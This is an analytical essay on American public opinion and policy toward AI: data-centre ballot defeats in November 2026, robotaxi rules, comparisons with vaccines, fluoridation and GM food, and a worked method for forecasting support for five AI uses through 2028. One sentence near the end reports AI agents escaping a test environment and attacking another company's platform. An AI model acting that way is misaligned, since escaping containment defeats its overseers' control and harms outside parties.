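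The rules determine which side has to act. In Massachusetts and Illinois, robotaxi companies need a new law, so their opponents win if legislators do nothing. In California, the companies already have permits, so opponents need someone to intervene. A data centre often needs a town to rezone land and may also need new power lines, which gives opponents several chances to block it. Some cities also let residents put a ban on the ballot themselves.

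This helps to explain why national opinion is a poor guide to which technology gets limited. Most Americans would feel uncomfortable in a driverless car, and most oppose new data centres. But Waymo needed permission from a few state agencies to reach millions of Californians, while data centre developers need approval from each town where they want to build.

### The elections of November 2026

On 3 November, data centres lost 40 of 41 local votes on whether to restrict them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). CNBC, quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), counted ten states with such votes, while Ruddock counted thirteen.

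Ohio had some of the clearest results. Ten cities and villages where the campaign group Conserve Ohio was active amended their charters to restrict very large data centres, and in several of them more than 70% of voters voted in favour. A few of the measures targeted a particular project, while others came before any developer had made a proposal.

Voters' reasons for opposing data centres were mostly local. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, mentions electricity costs and local control. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports anger over utility bills and pollution.

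Data centres did much worse than fluoridation, which won about four in ten of its early referendums. Voter confusion may have hurt fluoridation, but it explains the Ohio results less easily, since an unsure voter who wanted to leave the charter alone would have voted against the restrictions. Still, the 41 places are not typical of the country, because campaigners are most likely to force a vote where they expect to win.

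Critics of data centres also won important offices. In Georgia, where the effect of data centres on electricity bills had become an election issue, Democrats took control of the state's utility commission for the first time since 1996. The state's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, has called for a pause in data-centre construction, as has Hannah Pingree in Maine. Before defeating the governor of Texas, Gina Hinojosa urged him to impose a moratorium until legislators could pass restrictions.

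These victories are weaker evidence than the ballot measures. Democrats did well across the country, and voters were also angry about the cost of living and the Trump administration. Ruddock, who supports the campaigns against data centres, accepts that statewide races are rarely decided by a single issue. Democrats would probably have won many of the same races without the issue of data centres, although Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway*, treats hatred of them as the main lesson of the election. Michigan's new senator, Abdul El-Sayed, presented data centres as part of the affordability problem, which makes the two issues hard to separate.

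Affiliates of Leading the Future, an AI industry political fund whose donors include a co-founder of OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent millions on races in several states. Ruddock reports that the spending produced few visible results. However, the fund's candidates might have done even worse without the money.

The elections therefore show that data centres can decide a local vote. They are much weaker evidence of opinion on AI itself, because none of these ballot measures was about whether people should be able to use it or whether companies should build more capable systems. The robotaxi bills are also narrow, since Mullin's would regulate how the cars behave in emergencies and the Illinois bill would allow a trial. The clearest national vote on limits was about who may set them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a plan to stop states from regulating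 AI for ten years, which left governors and legislatures free to respond to their voters.

### How much opposition has stopped

Sceptics can reasonably say that this hostility has blocked very little. In November, 40 of the more than 35,000 cities, towns and townships in the United States voted to restrict data centres, and some of them had no project to stop. New York's moratorium lasts a year, and developers can build in other states in the meantime. Waymo provides about 51,000 passenger trips a day in California alone, despite the blackout and the traffic jams, and even though most Americans would not feel comfortable in one of its cars.

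Bans on data centres also do not restrict the use of AI. Someone in Granville, Ohio, who voted to keep large data centres out could still use a chatbot that runs on computers in another state. Local bans can slow AI as a whole only if they make computing power scarcer or more expensive everywhere. Gradient Flow expects many bans to move construction elsewhere instead, perhaps to places with weaker environmental rules and less public oversight.

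But counting refusals understates the effect of opposition. A company that expects to be refused may never propose a project, so the count misses it. Opposition can also change the terms for projects that go ahead. Two years ago developers shopped around for subsidies, and now some officials think they can offer none and ask for larger payments to the community. These terms make each data centre more expensive, but they don't show up in a count of refusals.

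Counting the places that have refused also understates their size. New York City is the country's biggest city, and Massachusetts and Illinois contain two more major taxi markets. For data centres, Texas is one of the states where developers could go when others turn them away, and Georgia is a centre of new construction. Both states have elected governors who called for a pause, though neither governor had taken office by early December 2026.

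## Forecasting acceptance and backlash for advanced AI

AI company leaders tend to expect public hostility to fade once AI has benefited people enough, while several writers on AI policy expect hostility to grow as AI becomes more capable. The history of older technologies helps somewhat in judging between these views and provides a starting point for forecasts about particular uses of AI.

### Two expectations

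Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in August 2026 that ordinary people suspect companies, governments and the tech industry of planning to cheat them, and that advertising will not win back their trust. Instead, he wrote, "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer" (quoted in Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*). In a longer extract on Simon Willison's blog (2026), Amodei admits that AI companies have not yet delivered on their big promises.

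Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, similarly warns in PC Gamer's *Microsoft CEO warns that we must 'do something useful' with AI* (2026) that AI will lose the "social permission" to use scarce energy unless it does something useful for people. Sam Altman of OpenAI puts some of the blame on communication. In Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’* (2026), he admits that the industry has explained AI's benefits badly. On this point, the evidence from older technologies favours Amodei, because people discount good news from sources they distrust, however well those sources explain it.

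Moran, a partner at the communications firm Brunswick, gives the fullest forecast of this kind in *AI's Rough Road*, probably written in late 2023. He expected opinion to "get far worse before it gets better". Some event would then bring regulation and new social norms, and fear would ease as people experienced AI's benefits. His precedents are lifts and electricity. People were afraid of lifts until Elisha Otis demonstrated a safety brake in the 1850s, and President Benjamin Harrison refused to touch the White House light switches. But Moran chose two technologies that nearly everyone now uses, so they can't show how often fear fades. Lifts were also easy to accept, because passengers get the benefit within a minute and can take the stairs instead.

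In *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, makes the opposite forecast. He predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. He starts from estimates that the abilities of the best models double about every four months, which would make them some 250 times more capable by the election. He expects voters to lose jobs, face new threats from hackers and worry about government monitoring, and then to demand limits. The 250 figure comes from eight doublings (2⁸ = 256), and disruption need not grow in proportion to capability. Marcus, in *The growing AI backlash*, had also predicted that a backlash would be a major factor in that election.

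*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a May 2026 newsletter essay from Free Systems, makes a more precise forecast. It distinguishes anxiety from backlash, which requires concrete demands for punitive policies. It predicts that the real backlash will begin when unemployment rises by two percentage points, a threshold it calls arbitrary, and the public clearly blames AI. Some backlash, by this definition, has arrived for other reasons. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on artificial superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). In November, voters restricted data centres, mostly over electricity bills and local control.

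Both sides expected opinion to worsen at first, so the decline so far doesn't favour either. Their predictions differ for the period after AI produces a large benefit. If Amodei is right, a cancer cure should improve people's view of AI in general and make them less keen to limit it. If McGuire is right, concern should rise after big gains in AI's abilities, even useful ones, and AI should climb the list of voters' priorities. Moran's forecast is harder to test because it gives no date for the recovery, so he can respond to any bad poll by saying that the low point is still to come.

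### Past cases as a reference class

Forecasters often start from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to suggest what usually happens. The first table describes how the typical patient, consumer or passenger experienced the benefit of each of eight technologies. The entries are judgements, and a reader could reasonably disagree with several of them.

| Case | Personal | Visible | Quick | Optional | Moral refusal | Veto points |
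|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox inoculation in Boston | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some | Some |
| IVF | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some | Few |
| Insulin from modified bacteria | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little | Few |
| Robotaxis | Yes | Partly | Yes | For riders | Little | Varies by state |
| Covid-19 vaccines | Yes | Partly | Yes | At first | Some | Few |
| Childhood vaccines | Yes | No | No | Partly | Some | Few |
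| Fluoridation | Yes, but small | No | No | No | Some | Many |
| GM food | Rarely | No | No | Partly | Widespread | Many |

The second table gives the outcomes.

| Case | Opinion | Use | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox inoculation in Boston | Leading opponent changed his mind | From rare to normal in 43 years | Town voted to allow it in 1764 |
| IVF | 82% of Americans called it morally acceptable in 2024 | Became routine | Legal, with disputes over embryos |
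| Insulin from modified bacteria | Europeans rated GM medicines among the most useful applications | Became routine | Court delayed a German plant |
| Robotaxis | Support in San Francisco rose from 44% to 67% | 1.53 million rides a month in California | Licensed in California, kept out of New York |
| Covid-19 vaccines | Waiting group shrank from 39% to 6% | Almost 75% of American adults in 11 months | Some employers required them |
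| Childhood vaccines | "Extremely important" fell from 64% to 40% | MMR coverage fell from 95.2% to 92.5% | Some states eased exemptions |
| Fluoridation | Lost most American referendums | Reached 171 million Americans | Two states banned it in 2025 |
| GM food | American worry about health rose from 39% to 51% | Most American maize and soya | Many European countries banned growing it |

People came to accept all three technologies whose benefit was personal, visible, quick and optional, although inoculation took two generations. Fluoridation and GM food lacked most of these features and still face strong opposition. IVF overcame much of the moral refusal it met, so such refusal was less decisive than one might think.

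Eight cases can't show which feature matters most, because the features tend to occur together. The selection is also biased towards technologies that people fought over, since those are the ones historians and pollsters study, and the tables leave out the many that nobody resisted. AI also fits more than one row of the first table. A chatbot resembles the technologies at the top, while a data centre looks to its neighbours like those at the bottom.

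### A method and a worked example

A forecast therefore has to concern one use of AI at a time. It can proceed in five steps:

1. Name the use, the population and the date, and say whether the forecast is about opinion, personal use or law.
2. Divide the public into people who accept the use (A), people who are waiting (W) and people who refuse it whatever its benefits.
3. Estimate the conversion rate (c), the share of those waiting who will accept it by the date.
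4. Estimate the loss rate (l), the share of those accepting who will turn against it because of its harms or because its ability alarms them.
5. Ask who can block the use, or who would have to act to stop it.

Steps two to four give the level of support:

support = A × (1 − l) + W × c

In the earlier example, 30 of 100 people accept AI for a particular job, 45 are waiting and 25 refuse. The first row assumes that the AI does become better. Its conversion rate is 54%, the share of KFF's wait-and-see group who had a covid-19 vaccine within five months, and its loss rate is a guess of 10%. Support then rises from 30 to about 51 (30 × 0.9 + 45 × 0.54). The other rows change one or two of these inputs.

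| Change to the inputs | Support out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 51 |
| Only 25% of those waiting convert | 38 |
| 30% of those accepting turn away | 45 |
| Both of the above | 32 |
| Half of those "waiting" are really refusing | 39 |
| 24% of those refusing also convert | 57 |

Several small, plausible changes turn a bare majority into a clear minority. The fifth row matters most for polling, because pollsters can't easily distinguish people who are waiting from people who are politely refusing.

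Recent polls allow a rough test of the method. In Quinnipiac's April 2025 poll, 38% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives and 18% gave no answer. If those 18% were waiting for results, the same two rates would have forecast 44% (38 × 0.9 + 18 × 0.54). Eleven months later the figure was 34%. People who gave no answer may not have been waiting, but a ten-point miss suggests that the vaccine rate is too high for AI. Americans could get the vaccine free during an epidemic, and many faced pressure from employers.

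The fifth step can change the forecast substantially. Suppose a use needs approval from a regulator, a legislature and a court, each with an 80% chance of approving it. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all three approve is only 51% (0.8³). The real chance is probably higher, since the three institutions respond to many of the same events. If the use is already legal, its opponents face this difficulty instead, because a new restriction has to survive every stage.

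### Predicting which uses people accept

*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to choose the starting values. The researchers recruited 600 people in the United States online, matched to the population by sex, age and politics, and kept 589 after excluding those who failed attention checks, answered too quickly or looked like bots. Each participant judged 12 randomly chosen uses or treatments of AI from a list of 100. They ticked whether each was risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability, and then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

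| Use of AI | Acceptability | Saw a benefit | Saw a risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support in a personal crisis | 4.25 | 62% | 37% |
| Sorting emergency patients by urgency | 3.75 | 39% | 68% |
| Replacing a worker because AI is more efficient | 3.68 | 63% | 35% |
| Following advice too complex for any human to understand | 3.06 | 21% | 77% |
| Medical advice with no health professional | 2.98 | 23% | 88% |
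| Romance with a voice or text AI | 2.11 | 23% | 46% |
| Robot surgery with no doctor present | 1.90 | 28% | 96% |
| Deciding to launch conventional bombs or missiles | 1.34 | 11% | 97% |

Eriksson and colleagues predicted the average rating of each of 100 uses from the five qualities, using a model fitted to the other 99. The predictions accounted for 91.4% of the variation in ratings, compared with 69.6% when the model used only risk and benefit. The other qualities help explain ratings such as the one for replacing a worker, which averaged below neutral even though most people saw a benefit and only about a third saw a risk.

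Their model also gives an idea of how much a demonstrated benefit could raise acceptability. For personal uses, acceptability was 2.72 points higher if everyone saw a benefit than if nobody did, with the other qualities held equal. If the share who see a benefit in AI medical advice rose from 23% to 73%, acceptability would rise by about 1.4 points, from 2.98 to just above neutral. For uses by organisations, the difference was only 1.05 points, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The same 50-percentage-point rise in perceived benefit would raise the acceptability of AI diagnosis of mental illness from 3.10 to about 3.6, still below neutral.

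These calculations compare different uses at one time, and people may call a use beneficial because they already approve of it. To check for this, Eriksson and colleagues compared people who accepted a use with people who rejected it. The two groups largely agreed on which uses were risky (a correlation of 0.69) but hardly agreed on which were beneficial (0.20). When the researchers averaged the two groups' answers to remove the influence of approval, the five qualities still predicted 46.6% of the variation. The headline figure is therefore too high to use for forecasting, and perceived benefit is the least reliable of the five qualities.

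People who had experienced a use of AI tended to find it more acceptable. The typical correlation was 0.34 for personal uses and 0.21 for organisational ones. The organisational correlation is more interesting because people often don't choose the AI their employer or bank uses, so self-selection explains less of it.

### Forecasts for five uses

The next table applies the method to American opinion at the end of 2028. All the inputs are rough guesses informed by the ratings above and the studies of moral opposition, and none of the exact numbers comes from a survey. The conversion rates are lower than the vaccine rate because of the failed test. The order of the results is more reliable than their levels.

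| Use | Accept now | Waiting | Refuse | Conversion rate | Loss rate | Support in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI diagnosis that a doctor checks | 40 | 40 | 20 | 40% | 10% | 52 |
| Replacing workers with AI | 30 | 40 | 30 | 30% | 30% | 33 |
| Romantic AI companions | 20 | 40 | 40 | 20% | 20% | 24 |
| Weapons that fire without human approval | 25 | 35 | 40 | 20% | 20% | 27 |
| Systems that exceed human experts, with no human able to check them | 20 | 50 | 30 | 30% | 40% | 27 |

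**Medical AI** has the best prospects of acceptance, because patients benefit directly and can often refuse it. Doctors and regulators can delay it, but voters rarely decide whether it is used. A cancer cure of the kind Amodei envisions would probably make people more accepting of medical AI, with less effect on their views of other uses. A patient who recovers may credit the drug or the doctor and never think about the software that found the molecule. Insulin from genetically modified bacteria saved lives for decades, but this did not persuade Europeans to eat genetically modified maize.

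**Workplace automation** benefits employers and customers while workers bear the losses. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that only 7% of Americans expected AI to increase jobs, a share that had not changed significantly since the previous autumn even though AI use had grown. Employers can still adopt AI without public approval. AIgazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* reports that a panel of experts who regularly make forecasts about AI predicted it would assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, up from 4.1%.

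Job losses could alarm far more people than those laid off. Free Systems cites research in which voters judged the economy by how people like themselves were doing. If layoffs raised the loss rate in the table from 30% to 60%, support would fall from 33 to 24. Until spring 2026, however, state bills on AI and work were modest, and most concerned worker monitoring or automated decisions such as hiring and firing.

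Use of **AI companions** will probably rise much faster than approval of them. In the survey by Eriksson and colleagues, 91% called romance with a voice or text AI unnatural, but a lonely person can try it in private without anyone's permission. AIgazine reports an expert forecast that 15% of adults will use AI companions by 2030 and 30% by 2040. Legal limits are most likely to apply to children's use. In one poll that Axios cites, 90% of women over 50 were concerned about the lack of national standards to protect children from AI, and Free Systems found that state bills already focused on child safety and schools.

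The public can observe little of **military AI** and refuse almost none of it. *Beyond Killer Robots* reports that people in all nine countries surveyed were least accepting of a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of the scale only in Britain. Americans rated letting AI launch bombs or missiles far lower, perhaps because that question mentioned neither defence nor an enemy.

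Support for military AI was much higher among people who saw more benefit in AI generally. It was also higher, though by less, among people who saw more risk, which contradicts the affect heuristic. One explanation is that people who think AI is dangerous don't want a rival to have more of it. Governments can adopt AI weapons in secret, so public opinion will probably matter less here than in the other four cases.

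Systems that exceed human experts are the hardest case, because their success would persuade some people and frighten others. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey in which over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies. That support is not evidence that they want a ban, because a developer could meet such standards and continue its work.

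Even if a clear majority supported a ban, it would be hard to enact. The bill from Sanders and Casar would have to pass both houses of Congress and be signed by President Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight and whose term lasts until January 2029. Given these obstacles, the chance that it becomes law by the end of 2028 is probably below 5%.

Opponents have a better chance of slowing these systems indirectly, by blocking data centres. Axios reports in *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) that analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley called public pushback an emerging "binding constraint". In *‘Clearly, people hate data centers’*, Osmonbekov (2026) counts at least 48 projects, worth $156 billion, that local resistance had blocked or stalled. Companies may also stop for their own reasons. According to ThePrint's *Sam Altman totally gets it* (2026), OpenAI slowed the training of its most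 advanced models after AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked another company's platform.

### When AI moves faster than opinion

A conversion rate means little without a time period. The vaccine rate covered five months, but acceptance of inoculation took decades. If it takes ten years for half of those waiting to convert, then at a constant rate only 13% will have converted after two years (1 − 0.5^0.2). In the worked example, that lowers projected support from 51 to 33, barely above the initial 30.

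Advanced AI may arrive in less than ten years. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, the median forecast for the first "weakly general" AI, a single system that can pass several different tests, is June 2028. Such a system would not have to outperform top experts at everything. AIgazine reports that the expert panel gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, which would include AI that surpasses people at software engineering.

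Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) that most of the panel's forecasts were much more cautious than AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. The experts also disagreed a good deal with one another, so the speed of AI progress is a very uncertain input to forecasts of acceptance and backlash.

Rapid progress especially weakens the wait-and-see process, because someone who waits a year to judge an AI system will be offered a newer one with different abilities and faults. People who waited a year to see how others fared with a vaccine could still take the same vaccine. People may also experience AI's harms before its benefits, since a company can replace staff in months while a new cancer drug needs years of trials. Juma thought people were most likely to resist a technology when the harms came first.

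Public opinion can change quickly when people get to try a technology. Support for robotaxis in San Francisco rose by 23 points in under two years. Laws often change more slowly, so if a technology advances rapidly, businesses may already depend on it by the time its opponents win a vote.

### Existing forecasts and what to watch

A play-money market listed by Mantic gave a 23% chance of an international moratorium on the most advanced AI before 2034, through a formal agreement or coordinated policy with serious enforcement. Traders in such markets risk no real money and have little reason to correct a forecast that won't be settled for years. About 10% seems more reasonable because the United States and China would both have to accept limits on a technology in which they compete, but this is also a judgement.

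State pauses on data centres are much more likely. Three incoming governors have called for one, so there is perhaps a 70% chance that at least one more state follows New York by the end of 2027.

Several regular measures would help show which expectation is more accurate. One is public opinion on the pace of AI development. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of adults chose "too fast" and only 8% "too slow". Another is the share of voters who name AI as the country's most important issue, which was at most 1% in an April 2026 Fox News poll cited by Free Systems. The thresholds in the last two columns are guesses at how large a change would exceed ordinary variation.

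| Indicator | Latest figure | Would favour Amodei | Would favour McGuire |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 52% | Below 45% | Above 60% |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | 64% | Below 50% | Above 75% |
| AI will increase jobs (Axios) | 7% | Above 15% | Below 5% |
| AI is the most important issue (Fox News) | At most 1% | Still about 1% in 2028 | 10% or more in 2028 |
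| Local moratoriums on data centres (Osmonbekov) | Over 120 proposals by July 2026 | Towns let them expire | Limits spread from buildings to the use of AI |

We can't tell from any of these figures why opinion moved. Researchers could test this better by interviewing the same patients before and after a hospital introduced AI diagnosis, and comparing them with patients at hospitals that had not yet introduced it. They could ask both groups about medical AI, AI in general and political limits on AI. If patients came to like AI diagnosis but still wanted a pause on data centres, even a cancer cure might not have the effect Amodei hopes for.
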